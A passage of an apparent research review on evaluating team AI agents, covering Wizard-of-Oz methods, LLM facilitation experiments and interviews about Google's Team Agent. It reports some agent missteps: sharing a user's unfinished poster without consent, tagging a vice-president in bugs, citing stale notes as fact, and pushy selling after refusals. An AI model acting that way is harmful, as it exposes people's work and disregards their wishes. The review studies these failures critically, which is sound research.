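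Wizards also make mistakes. One participant said, "I'm going to direct you to a new area to clean." Under the study's rules, the robot should have asked where to clean, but the wizard, who had only a moment to interpret the sentence, made the robot say that it did not understand.

The study shows that even a careful team with a written protocol relied on anticipation, improvisation and repair. A report that said only "a wizard controlled the robot according to a script" would omit this. Only 21 people took part, and the analysis covers a few episodes in detail, so it cannot show how often wizards prevent or cause a system's failures.

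### The operator's share of the result

The main argument against generalising from wizard studies is that they measure a design as run by a particular person. That person contributes tact, an understanding of the situation and a sense of when to stay silent, none of which is in the design. Software running the same design without these abilities may get a different result.

The wizard's decision to stay silent is the easiest contribution to overlook. Suppose the rule is to offer a meeting when two people have disagreed for forty messages. The wizard sees the fortieth message arrive but waits, because the last ten were jokes and one of the engineers has just given in. The chat log doesn't show this decision, so unless the wizard records the offers they chose not to make, the researchers will attribute the restraint to the rule.

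In an invented example, an agent scores +2 for each interruption the team welcomes and −3 for each one it doesn't. If the team welcomes nine of a wizard's ten interruptions, the wizard scores 9 × 2 − 1 × 3 = +15. If it welcomes six of a model's ten, the model scores 6 × 2 − 4 × 3 = 0. The design is the same in both cases, including the trigger and wording. Someone relying on the wizard study would recommend a feature that gives the team no net benefit once the model runs it.

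If an operator's interruptions are apt with probability p, the average score per interruption is 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3, which is positive only if p is above 0.6. The result also depends on the penalty for a misfire, which is hard to estimate in a single session with strangers. If the penalty were 6 points, the wizard would still score +12, but the model would fall to −12.

A wizard study that makes two designs look better than they are may also rank them in the wrong order. Suppose the need for help is clear in five of the ten moments and doubtful in the other five. An eager design speaks every time, and a reserved design speaks only in the clear cases.

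| Operator | Apt in the 5 clear cases | Apt in the 5 doubtful cases | Score of the eager design | Score of the reserved design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard | 5 | 4 | +15 | +10 |
| Model | 4 | 2 | 0 | +5 |

The wizard handles doubtful cases well enough that the eager design is better with a wizard. The model loses five points on them, so it should keep quiet in those cases. A company that chose between the designs based on the wizard study would pick the wrong one.

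Researchers still need to measure how much worse models are than wizards, if at all. The figure of six in ten is invented, and a good current model might do as well as a person in many threads. Researchers could give the model the recorded threads from the wizard study, ask it at each message whether it would speak, and have the participants judge its choices. This works best up to the wizard's first interruption, because after that the conversation might have gone differently with the model in the wizard's place.

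### Scripts, speed and deliberate mistakes

A strict script can remove the operator's influence, but only if following it takes no judgement. If the rule is to post a fixed sentence after the fortieth message, a simple program could do the wizard's job. But a wizard told to post it when two people are "in conflict" must still decide what counts as conflict. Training does not entirely remove this freedom. Pettersson and Wik cite a 2010 study by Lee, Mott and Lester in which wizards with the same protocols and training still differed in how they dealt with participants.

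The researcher can instead restrict what the wizard knows. In an early study with Ozlab, a simulation tool from Karlstad University, wizards in later sessions could no longer see into the test room or hear the participant. They received only what a real program would have received, such as mouse movements. For a team agent, the researcher could similarly show the wizard only the text of one thread, without names the wizard might recognise. The wizard would still understand the text as a person does, but could not use what they had heard about who dislikes whom.

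A wizard can also make a design look worse than it is, because a person is slower than an LLM agent, which can read a long document or compare eight calendars in seconds. Pettersson and Wik mention a study of gesture controls in which the wizard took over a minute to simulate some of the users' actions, which frustrated the users. Suppose that an agent's most useful interruption is "you decided the opposite in March", with a link to the old thread. A wizard who needs ten minutes to find the thread will post it after the engineers have moved on, and the researchers will record a useful interruption as a nuisance.

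The direction of the error therefore depends on what an interruption requires. Wizard studies will tend to overrate features that need social judgement, such as the meeting offer, and underrate those that need speed or a large memory. Since one team agent may have both kinds of feature, a researcher cannot correct the error by taking a fixed percentage off every result.

Another solution is to make the wizard fail on purpose. *Design by simulation* considers a speech recogniser that gets 95% of words right, and concludes that a wizard could hardly introduce errors in a random 5% of cases while also holding a conversation. Software could add the errors if the wizard typed fast enough. The listening typewriter already worked this way, losing words that were not in its dictionary.

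A wizard may match a model's error rate without making the same kinds of errors. The handbook criticizes descriptions of speech systems for giving the error rate but seldom describing the errors. A simulated team agent would raise the same problem. Software could tell the wizard to make four offers in ten at random moments, which would match the model's score in the example, but a real model's mistakes might not be random. It might take the teasing of two old friends for a quarrel every time, and four mistaken offers to the same pair could annoy them far more than four spread across a team of eight. A researcher would have to test the model to learn its pattern of errors, and could then use the model instead of the wizard.

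Deliberate mistakes are more useful when no model exists yet. The researcher can vary the wizard's accuracy between groups, so that five, seven or nine in ten interruptions are appropriate, and see at which level people stop finding the agent worthwhile. The researcher can then give developers a target, such as "do not release this feature below seven in ten", without claiming that a model will reach it.

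The Linköping group, by contrast, gave its wizards no particular limits to imitate. Dahlbäck and colleagues argued that nobody could say what future systems would be able to do, and that people are very bad at consistently playing a partner with limited understanding. This was reasonable because they were studying how people write to a computer that understands them, but it would be a poor choice for studying how a team copes with an agent that often misunderstands.

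### Language models as wizards

If the final product will be a language model, a language model can also play the wizard. *On LLM Wizards* tested this in 2023 by having GPT-4 stand in for an imagined specialised chatbot that persuades people to buy electric cars. The researchers first generated 131 conversations between two copies of GPT-4, one as the wizard and one as the participant, to check that the wizard was safe for people to use. Then 56 people recruited online chatted with the wizard, called "Jamie", for twelve turns.

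Participants rated their conversations with Jamie highly, with averages of 4.42 out of 5 for quality and 4.40 for rapport. But two experts who read 25 of these conversations found the wizard "politely pushy". It kept selling after people had clearly said they did not want an electric car, and it did not suggest leasing one. It also assumed that people could charge a car at home overnight, and showed little sympathy when they said they could not afford one. The researchers also compared 25 simulated conversations, but these faults were evident only in the conversations with people.

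Many participants recognised Jamie as a bot because it typed faster than a person could. Older wizard studies had the opposite problem, because the wizard was too slow to pass for a machine. Jamie was a machine meant to pass as a person, so participants' beliefs about their partner also differed from those in an ordinary wizard study.

Using a model as the wizard removes much of the human tact that would otherwise inflate the result, and it costs less and avoids fatigue. But a different model or set of instructions may produce different behaviour. The researchers did not intend GPT-4 to become the finished chatbot, so its pushiness is evidence about GPT-4 in 2023 and a warning to the developers of the final product. If the wizard and the product use the same model and instructions, the study is a prototype test rather than a simulation. Even then, a twenty-minute conversation with one person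 would not show when the model would speak in a group of eight.

### What the method can show before an agent exists

The method is still useful despite these objections, because many of the questions it addresses are about people, such as how they will speak to a machine. Fraser and Gilbert (1991), in *Effects of system voice quality on user utterances in speech dialogue systems*, compared 100 flight enquiries between people with 100 in which a wizard simulated a computer. Callers in the simulation were not told what was answering them, and concluded that it was a computer. Their language differed significantly from that of the human conversations and was generally easier for a computer to analyse. Developers could learn this before they had a system that could understand speech.

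Dahlbäck and colleagues argue that such findings are fairly safe even though participants are only playing a role. Someone pretending to buy a holiday may not compare the options as carefully as a real customer, but will probably use pronouns the same way, since people have little conscious control over them. This distinction is useful, but some habits of speech still differ between laboratory studies and real use. Pettersson and Wik describe research at a telephone company where wizards answered calls from real customers, and filled pauses such as "er" were twice as common as in laboratory studies.

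Wizard studies also reveal what people expect. When the Linköping group asked what a computer would find hardest about language, participants most often mentioned spelling and large vocabularies. Nobody mentioned pronouns or the thread of a conversation, although their own messages depended heavily on both. The designer of a team agent could learn that engineers expect the agent to know about a decision they made in a corridor. The engineers would expect this whether a person or a model operated the agent.

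A feature's failure with a good wizard is better evidence about the future product than a success, provided that the feature did not fail because the wizard was slow or badly informed. If engineers resent a meeting offer even when a tactful wizard makes it at just the right moment, a clumsier model is unlikely to change their minds. In the invented example, a feature that scored below zero with the wizard would have been safe to drop.

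In *Diplomat*, a researcher posing as the agent followed written rules during group discussions. The study is good evidence that particular rules can help or disturb a group that has to reach a conclusion about a matter of opinion, and it gives good reason to revise the rules before programming them. It cannot show how often the software will apply the rules at the wrong moment, or how colleagues with a real deadline will react.

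Wizards can work with real organisations too. In 2003 White and Lutters studied a planned system that would let staff at different organisations draw on one another's expertise and records. In place of the system, the researchers wrote down questions from staff at each of three sites and carried them by hand to the other two. Staff there searched their own databases and printed any solutions they found, and the researchers carried the printouts back. The researchers avoided email and fax so they could watch people make sense of the answers. The participants knew how the study worked.

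The questions came from people's own work, so the study can support claims about what staff ask, whether another organisation's records help them, and what hinders sharing. It provides little evidence of how often they would use a system that answered in seconds, because they had to wait for someone to bring each answer on foot. It also cannot show whether software would choose the right records.

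A hidden wizard in a standing team's chat also raises a privacy problem, because a stranger would be reading everything the team wrote. Fraser and Gilbert objected to deceiving participants at all, and Dahlbäck and colleagues replied that an honest explanation afterwards was enough. That reply is more convincing for a study about an imaginary holiday than for one that exposes a month of messages about salaries and customers. Pettersson and Wik recommend telling users of live systems that a person may be monitoring them. Telling them need not ruin the study. In a 1993 experiment with a simulated assistant called Turvy, participants knew that a person was behind it but still spoke to it more curtly than to the researcher beside them.

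Fatigue also limits how long a person can simulate an agent. An experienced Ozlab wizard working alone could manage about three sessions a day, each with 30 to 60 minutes of actual simulation. At that rate, covering one team's chat for one working day would take several wizards, and covering it for six months would cost more than most research projects can afford.

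## Temporary laboratory teams and standing work teams

When a live language model replaces the wizard, the timing of the messages and the mistakes in them come from the model, but the people in the chat may still be strangers who will never meet again. Since 2025, several research groups have tested live models in small teams. Most were temporary teams that the researchers formed for one session and then dissolved.

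### How the teams differ

| Feature | Temporary laboratory team | Standing work team |
|---|---|---|
| Shared history | None, or a one-minute icebreaker | Months or years of joint work, old arguments, private shorthand |
| Hierarchy | Everyone has the same rank | Managers, senior staff and newcomers |
| Stakes | A fee and perhaps a small bonus | Deadlines, reputations, promotions |
| Common files | A task sheet | Documents, code and old messages that anyone can search |
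| Expected future contact | None | Tomorrow morning |

These features can occur separately. A surgical team formed for one operation has a strict hierarchy and very high stakes but may have no shared history. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, an experiment at Procter & Gamble, employees worked on real product problems, but the researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs. A laboratory could also invite a team that has existed for years.

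The main live-model experiments did not compare strangers with colleagues, so the effect on standing teams, e in the reweighting formula, is still unknown. Any prediction about it has to come from the mechanism behind each result, so it helps to ask which feature of the team the result depends on. For example, if people dislike an agent's message because it embarrasses them, expected future contact probably matters more than shared files.

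### An agent that does most of the talking

*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 teams of two students and an AI with 17 teams of three students. The consultant Graffius (2026) describes the set-up in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*. Each team spent 18 minutes in a text chat discussing a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. The AI, a small Google model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, played a fellow team member named "Clever Lamarr" and could write only about 40 words at a time.

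The AI still talked more than anyone else but added the least new information. Compared with students in the all-human teams, students who worked with it responded less to each other and reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status. These differences appeared almost immediately. Students also felt less valued in chats that the AI dominated more.

Part of this may be due to group size rather than AI. Students in mixed teams had one other person to talk to, while those in all-human teams had two. Nixon and colleagues used per-student measures to reduce the problem, but, as Graffius notes, the difference in group size remains. Adding an AI to teams of three students would have avoided it. The researchers also did not vary how much the AI talked, so students who already felt out of place may have written less and left more of the conversation to the AI.

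An earlier experiment from the same laboratory, reported in *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025), had a different result. It compared 37 teams of two students and GPT-4 with 37 teams of three students. The teams had 20 minutes to rank 15 items by their usefulness for survival after a crash on the moon. GPT-4 was also long-winded and repetitive, with messages about three times as long as the students'. It took slang literally when a student called the team's work "fire", and explained that fire cannot burn on the moon. But the students in these teams were no less responsive than those in all-human teams, and used more social language. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so whether a talkative agent harms a team's social behaviour seems to depend on such details, even in temporary teams.

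In a standing team, the average negative effect would probably be smaller. Colleagues can mute the agent, complain to whoever installed it or continue in another chat, which a student in an 18-minute session cannot do. Colleagues also know from the first day which member is the AI. Once the students in the GPT-4 experiment had worked out which member was the AI, they increasingly treated it as a secretary and asked it to go over the list again. A standing team might settle into using the agent this way within a week.

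The average could hide lasting harm to junior staff. Muting an agent takes some authority, and a new graduate is unlikely to do it if the team lead likes the agent. If the agent twice answers a question before the graduate has finished typing, the graduate may stop trying. In the laboratory this silence would end after 18 minutes, but at work colleagues may conclude that the graduate has little to contribute and stop asking. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) points out that people who work together have to build rapport and repair conflicts, whereas AI partners need none of this. Strangers can skip such talk with little harm, but a team that skips it may regret it at the next serious disagreement. To look for the effect on junior staff, researchers should count their messages separately from those of senior staff.

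### Words that spread from the agent

An agent may also influence how people later talk to each other without it. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) tested for this "spillover" in two randomised experiments.

In the first experiment, 97 people, each working alone, used a live version of ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version they had instructed to be either warm or formal. Each person then discussed the work face to face for about five minutes with an experimenter who did not know which version they had used. "Sorry" was common in the warm version's messages and rare in the formal version's, and the reverse was true of "regarding".

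The AI and the person were discussing the same complaints, so some overlap in their words was inevitable. The researchers therefore compared each remark with the messages that person had seen and with messages from the other version. On average, a remark shared 3.00 words with the messages the person had seen and 2.79 with those from the other version, or about one extra word in every five remarks. The effect is small, but random assignment makes the AI's wording the likely cause.

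In the second experiment, 20 teams of three or four people worked on a puzzle by video call for 40 minutes. Their "AI assistant" was a series of recorded messages played at fixed intervals, so it could not respond to anyone. Each team heard either a professional actor or a synthetic voice, giving either useful hints or irrelevant and misleading ones. After the assistant named one of the puzzle's main features, the share of references to that feature that used the assistant's term rose by about 6 percentage points overall, and by 15 points in teams that heard useful hints in a human voice. Teams also talked more about whatever the recording had just mentioned, although 77% of participants did not consider the assistant a team member.

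Neither experiment tested a live model in a team, since the first had no team and the second had no live model. It is reasonable to expect similar effects in that setting. Riedl and colleagues also say that their results do not establish how common such influence is in natural settings, and that they did not observe how shared language develops over days or weeks.

The most surprising result was that teams that heard useless messages in a robotic voice most often used the pronouns associated with close groups, while those that heard useless messages in a human voice rarely said "we". The researchers suggest that people united against an obvious outsider. This may well happen in an office where everyone jokes about the bot. However, each condition had only five teams, so one talkative team could account for much of the difference.

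A standing team should be harder to influence on familiar subjects. The puzzle used symbols with no standard names, so participants had no established terms for them. Engineers who have called a server "the old box" for three years will probably go on doing so. For new subjects, the effect could be larger and last longer than in the laboratory, because a working team keeps written records. If the agent files a bug under "sync failure" on Monday, people who search for it on Friday have to use that phrase, even if the fault has nothing to do with syncing.

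The agent may be slow to learn the team's words. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), people paired with an AI often proposed conventions that it did not adopt. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) reports that when a person described items for an AI to identify, the pair did not become more accurate over repeated rounds. This weakness would matter more in a standing team, which has more shorthand for the agent to misunderstand. An agent that can search the team's old messages might partly overcome it.

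### Agents that facilitate group decisions

The meeting offer is a form of facilitation, which means helping a group through its discussion without deciding for it. Three large experiments have tested LLMs in this role.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) and *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) both used a "hidden profile" task, in which each group member knows some facts that nobody else knows, and the group can identify the best option only by pooling them. Neither study gave the LLM these facts. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups instead discussed how to divide real donations among charities. This task has no correct answer, so the researchers measured how much closer the discussion brought the members' preferred divisions.

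| Task | Groups | What the LLM did | Result without the LLM | Result with the LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a host city | 281 groups of five, 70 of them with the LLM | GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and when someone addressed it | 31% chose the best city | 23% chose it, not a significant difference |
| Choose a job candidate | 138 groups of three, 92 of them with the LLM | GPT-5 posted only when it judged that a message would help | 32.6% agreed on the best candidate | 56.5% agreed on the best candidate |
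| Divide a charity budget | 225 groups of three, with and without the LLM in different rounds | Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised, or asked questions and gave nudges | Most groups already agreed closely | No significant gain in agreement |

In the city experiment, LLM facilitation led groups to share more information, as its designers intended. Groups mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 available facts than they did without facilitation, and every member contributed a new fact in 61% of groups, compared with 39%. But their decisions were no better. All five members had started with information that favoured the same wrong city, and the additional facts were apparently not enough to change their minds.

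In the candidate experiment, each time someone wrote, an LLM scored three possible messages from 0 to 100: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, or an argument against an emerging consensus. The facilitator posted only if the best score was above 70. Córdova and colleagues suggest that this design may explain why their groups improved. That is plausible, but their task was easier in one respect. Each of the three members started with information that favoured a different candidate out of three, so one member must have favoured the best candidate from the beginning. The groups were also smaller, the model was newer, and members received a bonus only if they all chose the best candidate. Nobody can tell from these two experiments which difference mattered.

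Colleagues may need less help than strangers with pooling facts, because they often know whom to ask. An engineer with a billing question goes straight to the person who wrote the billing code. But rank gives colleagues a reason to withhold facts that strangers would share. A junior engineer may know that the new database failed at a previous employer and keep quiet because the team lead has already chosen it. A nudge that gets the engineer to share this could be more useful than anything that happened in the city experiment.

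The LLM's nudges could also do more harm at work. In the city experiment, it addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, for instance to point out that "Red" had not spoken yet. Some participants welcomed this, but one felt pressured and singled out, even though the others knew this person only by a colour. At work, the same message would name a junior engineer in front of the team lead. Alsobay and colleagues warn that such discomfort may make people less receptive to later interventions, though their participants had only ten minutes for this to happen.

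The style of disagreement matters too. Arguing against a consensus was one of the three interventions in the successful candidate experiment. But in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) found that persistently contrarian AI teammates made discussions worse and lowered psychological safety, the sense that one can speak up without being punished or embarrassed. Supportive AI teammates improved discussions without affecting psychological safety. In the experiment, 905 people chatted for ten minutes in groups of up to three people, and the AI teammates posed as human participants.

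A standing team would know that the contrarian was an AI and might dismiss its objections more easily. This should reduce the harm, except when the agent correctly contradicts someone in front of their manager. Occasional dissent could be more useful at work than in the laboratory, since colleagues may agree with a manager for reasons unrelated to the facts, such as protecting their chances of promotion, which an agent doesn't need to do.

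### What people liked and what helped

In the charity experiment, participants significantly preferred discussions with an LLM facilitator, although the facilitator did not significantly increase agreement. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but Parisi and colleagues found in the transcripts that people's shares of the conversation were about as unequal as before. The researchers call this an "illusion of inclusion". Groups also wrote slightly less, averaging 14 human messages per discussion instead of 15.

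The facilitator also changed how groups divided the money. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the question-asking facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one, than with no facilitator. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and with nine charities and two facilitators they had 18 chances to find a difference. Even allowing for that, chance alone is unlikely to explain differences this large. The transcripts suggest that the LLM repeated divisions that members had proposed, which gave unusual proposals more weight.

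The effect of this kind of steering could grow in a standing team. The summaries had no further use after the experiment ended, but a working team may save the agent's summary as the record of the meeting and start next quarter's budget from its numbers. However, colleagues know each other's views and may notice when a summary gives too much weight to one person's suggestion.

It is harder to predict whether people would continue to like the agent. Parisi and colleagues suggest that the preference for it may partly reflect novelty, in which case it should fade. But participants who cared more about how the money was divided were less likely to prefer discussions without the LLM. People usually care about decisions at work, so higher stakes might make facilitation more welcome. In the city experiment, participants tended to prefer whichever kind of facilitation they had just experienced, including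 none. If habit has the same effect at work, a team's approval after six months would be weak evidence that the agent helps.

The candidate experiment is an even clearer case of preferences not matching results. Some groups of strangers had one facilitator that wrote to everyone, while in others each member received private messages. Both versions produced the right decision in 26 of 46 groups. Participants nevertheless rated the shared facilitator higher on all eight questions, with significant differences on seven, and some disliked the idea that others were receiving different messages.

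### The same offer to strangers and to colleagues

Suppose an agent makes the meeting offer to three strangers in a laboratory who are arguing about a host city, and none of them wants a meeting. One takes ten seconds to type "no thanks" and they carry on. They have no relationship, so nobody treats the refusal as a sign of how they get along.

Suppose the agent makes the offer to a senior and a junior engineer who have disagreed about a database all morning. Neither wants a meeting, and six colleagues can see the thread. Neither engineer had to respond to anything before the offer, but now declining it also means declining to talk to the other. If the senior engineer declines, the junior one may conclude that the matter is closed. If the junior engineer declines, it may look like a refusal to listen to someone more experienced. They could both accept out of politeness and lose half an hour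 each, or both ignore the offer and each see that the other had not accepted.

The refusal may take ten seconds here as well, so a researcher who measured only the time would record the same short delay in both settings. The greater harm would come later, if the junior engineer became more reluctant to disagree in public, and this could happen only in a team that continues to work together.

A standing team can also gain more when the agent suggests a conversation. Both engineers may want to talk, but each may think that suggesting it would look like admitting to a quarrel, so the agent can suggest it for them. Strangers gain little from this because they have no working relationship to put at risk by suggesting it themselves.

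The offer works only if both engineers want to meet. Suppose each wants a meeting in 60% of arguments, independently of the other. Both then want one in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of arguments. In the other 64%, the offer leads to a refusal, an awkward silence or a meeting that at least one of them did not want. Each engineer would have to want a meeting in about 71% of arguments for both to want one in half of them. In practice, their wishes are probably related, since both can see how heated the thread has become, and this would make it more likely that both want to meet.

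The agent could instead ask each engineer privately and mention a meeting in the thread only if both say yes. An engineer who said yes and heard nothing more could work out that the other had said no, but their six colleagues could not. The participants in the candidate experiment preferred a facilitator that wrote to everyone, so a designer who relied on their ratings would have the agent offer the meeting in the thread. A standing team might well prefer private messages for this feature.

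### What these experiments can find that interviews cannot

Random assignment is a considerable advantage. At a company, the first teams to adopt an agent may be the most enthusiastic or the most troubled, and either could explain why they differ from other teams a month later. In the candidate experiment, groups were randomly assigned a facilitator or none. The rise from 32.6% to 56.5% is therefore good evidence that the facilitator helped those groups, although with 46 groups in each condition, the true improvement could be much smaller or larger.

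Interviews would also be unlikely to reveal several of the mechanisms. People don't notice using one extra AI word in every five remarks, and those who divided the charity money could not have known what they would have given without a facilitator. Asked about participation, many would have said that the LLM made the discussion more inclusive, and the interviewer would have had no reason to doubt them. Colleagues could be equally mistaken about an agent they use every day.

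The researchers are mostly careful not to overgeneralize their results. Córdova and colleagues describe their groups as "three strangers who met once over text", and say it is unclear how the facilitator would perform among people with established relationships. Parisi and colleagues limit their findings to small groups and short discussions, and say that longer discussions might weaken or strengthen the effects.

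Running the same experiment with both strangers and standing teams could show whether the effect differs between them, but estimating that difference precisely requires many more groups. Suppose a researcher repeats the comparison between the shared facilitator and no facilitator, which involved 92 groups, with standing teams as half of the groups. The effect for each type of team is then estimated from half as many groups, and the difference between the two effects combines the uncertainty of both estimates. Its standard error is twice that of the original effect. To restore the original precision, the researcher would need four times as many groups, or 368, including 184 standing teams.

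A large reversal would be much easier to detect. If the facilitator harmed standing teams as much as it helped strangers, the difference between the two effects would be twice the original effect, offsetting the doubled standard error. With 92 groups, the researcher would then be about as likely to detect the reversal as the original effect, and would need to recruit only 46 standing teams.

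## Many users sharing one agent at work

The three strangers in the job-candidate experiment had equal rank and earned a bonus only if they all chose the best candidate, so an agent could treat them almost as a single user. Eight engineers who share a chat differ in what they want, what they may decide and what they may see. Sharing an agent therefore creates four difficulties that a personal assistant mostly avoids:

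- conflicting instructions: one engineer asks for a daily summary of the chat, and another tells the agent to stop posting summaries;
- unequal authority: the team lead sets the release date, but a junior engineer may have the final word on the billing code;
- uneven access: two of the eight know that a colleague is about to resign, and the agent has read their messages;
- side effects: a reply to one engineer also interrupts seven people who never addressed the agent.

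Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, treat this as a choice among actions. An agent with one user picks the action with the highest value to that person. An agent with several users should pick the action a with the highest total value, which in slightly simplified form is:

total value of a = Σ wᵢ × Uᵢ(a), summed over all users

Uᵢ(a) is the value of the action to person i, and wᵢ is that person's priority. Some actions are forbidden regardless of their total, such as revealing salaries to someone who isn't allowed to see them.

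Suppose an engineer asks a team's shared agent to post a daily summary of messages. The summary is worth +3 to each of five engineers, including the one who asked, and −4 to each of the other three, who already read every message. If everyone counts equally, the total is 5 × 3 − 3 × 4 = +3, so the agent should post it. If the team lead is one of the three and counts double, the total is 15 − 16 = −1, so the agent should not. A team is unlikely to have written down how much each member counts. An agent that considered only the engineer who asked would post the summary in both cases.

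A message to a group also has to suit every reader. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) points out that with N recipients and K private facts, there are N × K combinations in which a disclosure could be wrong. If each of eight colleagues has a 95% chance of being allowed to see a particular fact, independently of the others, the chance that all eight are allowed to see it is only 0.95⁸, or about 66%. In practice, colleagues often have the same access, which would raise this figure.

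### How Google set up Team Agent

Google deployed Team Agent in more than 20 of its own teams, including researchers, product teams and technical support groups. Qadri and colleagues report more than 41,000 conversation turns over five months, of which the agent produced more than 11,000, or roughly a quarter.

The agent had its own account, like an employee, and worked in chats, shared documents, code repositories and bug trackers. People could tag it, but it could also act unprompted, for instance by filing a bug that someone had mentioned in chat. Its developers instructed it to be friendly and sociable so that people would treat it as a teammate.

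Each team had a separate copy of the agent with its own memory and instructions. Every member signed a consent form before the agent joined. An administrator then chose the folders, documents and bug lists it could open, and members could adjust its access to individual files as they would for a colleague. Teams could also list the people who had agreed to receive private messages from it. The agent did not use these private conversations in the group chat. Anyone could add the tag #NoAgent to a message, document or bug to stop the agent from reading it.

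In June and July 2026, three researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 of the teams, for 45 minutes on average. Eleven of the 17 were software engineers. The researchers chose some people who had a good opinion of the agent and some who had a bad one, and asked each to describe a time when it had helped and a time when it had done harm. They used the agent as a probe, a device for provoking reactions, and did not try to measure whether it worked. The paper labels the interviewees P1 to P17.

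### Stale files, a vice-president and an unfinished poster

A team's shared folder contains current plans, abandoned drafts and notes on decisions that the team has since reversed. Team Agent treated all of these as equally current. It cited old notes in live discussions, and P4 described it as "overconfidently talking about it like it's the law of the land". When the team revised a document, the agent flagged the differences between versions as a contradiction. P1 described developers arriving one morning to notifications for a series of these comments, which took them away from their usual work. The agent also turned informal brainstorming into documents that, according to P3, nobody ever opened.

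A laboratory group would not have this problem, because it works from a task sheet the researcher wrote for the session. The researcher could add outdated files, but would have to decide how an agent is supposed to recognise them. In a working team, the only sign that a file is outdated may be that everyone remembers dropping the plan in March.

In P14's team, the agent tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, although the vice-president did not deal with individual bugs. Qadri and colleagues attribute the mistake to the agent treating everyone in the organisation as a participant in the work. A group of strangers with equal rank has no senior colleague for the agent to bother in this way. Evaluators who simply counted the agent's actions might have recorded all 16 tags as useful.

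Another problem concerned information rather than rank. P4 had left an unfinished poster in the team's folder. When a colleague asked how it was going, P4 said it was looking good and that they couldn't wait to show everyone. The agent then posted the link. It had access to the folder, but P4 had never agreed to show the poster to anyone. Participants in a one-hour session have no unfinished work of their own to protect. Those in the hidden-profile experiments even had a reason to reveal everything they knew.

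*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with artificial office tasks, suggests why an agent might make this mistake. The researchers labelled each fact in 265 scenarios by whether the agent should use it for the task and which people may see it. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol all the facts and told it to protect privacy. It passed on only 0.2% of personal facts that had nothing to do with the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to a useful fact, such as the medical reason for someone's absence. It also passed on 42.9% of facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision. The poster was highly relevant to the colleague's question, so an agent that treats relevance as permission would share it.

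Team Agent's users also worried about information moving between chats. P8 did not want the agent to carry what it learned in a chat of 20 people into one of 1,500. P10 wanted it to follow both the main chat and the team leads' private one, and to decide what not to share. The developers' strict separation of private and group conversations prevented some leaks, but it also stopped the agent from using in group chats what it heard in private. P9 compared the agent to a human programme manager, whose job includes acting in the group on things people have told them in private for that purpose.

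Designers of commercial products face the same choice. Anthropic's Claude Tag keeps separate notes for each channel, but Claude can also save notes from a public channel and read them anywhere in the company's workspace, including in private channels. If the public channel later becomes private, these workspace notes remain shared until an owner deletes them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns that an agent answering one person in a channel can also show the answer to people who have no access to the original data, and it recommends checking the audience's access before posting. Neither separate notes nor an access check would have protected P4's poster, because it was in the team's folder when the agent shared it in the team's chat.

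### Lively debates and silent colleagues

Team Agent could detect that a conversation was long, but often couldn't tell what kind it was. It misread the debate that P3 thought was going fine in the chat, took sarcasm literally, and once sent a private message objecting to the language and mood of a joke. P13 pointed out that the agent's meeting offers create a "social obligation" because someone has to turn them down.

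Colleagues who argue often and stay on good terms know that a heated thread between them is harmless. Strangers recruited for a study have no such history, so an agent that treats disagreement as conflict may look more accurate with them than with an established team. If the researcher has assigned the sides, participants also know in advance that there is a dispute to settle.

People at work often use an emoji reaction to signal that they have seen a request or dealt with it. P2 said that the agent's emoji reactions made these signals less clear. P4 described a "bystander effect" in which colleagues stayed silent after the agent reacted to a request for help, because they assumed that someone was handling the problem. Since the reaction had not solved anything, the person who asked was worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

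At work, eight busy people can each reasonably hope that another will answer a question. This would be hard to reproduce in a short session, because participants who share one task and have no other work have little reason to leave the question to somebody else.

An agent's reply can also prompt other people to respond. *Echoes of Norms* (2026) reports interviews about Civilbot, a bot that replies to hate speech in online communities. Some people felt no need to respond because the bot had already done so well, which resembles P4's account. Others took its good reply as encouragement to join in, and some stepped in because they thought it had replied badly. An agent that answers a technical question might therefore lead experts to stay quiet or to correct it.

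Some of Team Agent's users moved their conversations elsewhere. P10 took sensitive matters such as hiring to chats without the agent, and P13 moved to a private chat to keep a sense of autonomy. P7 said the agent felt like "big brother" and guessed that their team might be using the team chat less. After the agent sent messages about tone, P2 felt they had to be positive all the time.

Laboratory participants usually have only one chat, and speaking frankly in it won't damage their careers. Even in a company, a researcher who read only the team chat could miss frank discussion that had moved elsewhere, and mistake more polite messages for an improvement in how the team got on.

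### Successes and divided opinions

The agent's access to old files caused false corrections, but it also led to some of the agent's best results. When a technical lead asked Team Agent for interesting design documents, it found one that P5 had sent in the chat a month earlier and the lead had missed. The lead approved it. The agent also messaged P5 directly because P5's work had drifted from the team's plan, and P5 was glad of the correction. P7 said the agent had found a fault in a way that probably no human would have tried.

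A short laboratory session could easily hide these benefits as well, and so underrate a team agent. A group that met ten minutes ago has not lost a document from last month or had time to drift from a plan, so the agent has nothing to remember.

The agent also handled some group conversations well. It suggested moving a long exchange to a meeting, which P5 appreciated. In a channel of 1,500 people, it asked two users who were dominating the conversation to continue in a side thread, and P8 approved. Neither suggestion would have had much value in a group of three strangers, who have nobody else to disturb. These interventions relied on the length of the exchange and the number of people it disturbed, which software can measure much more easily than whether a debate is friendly.

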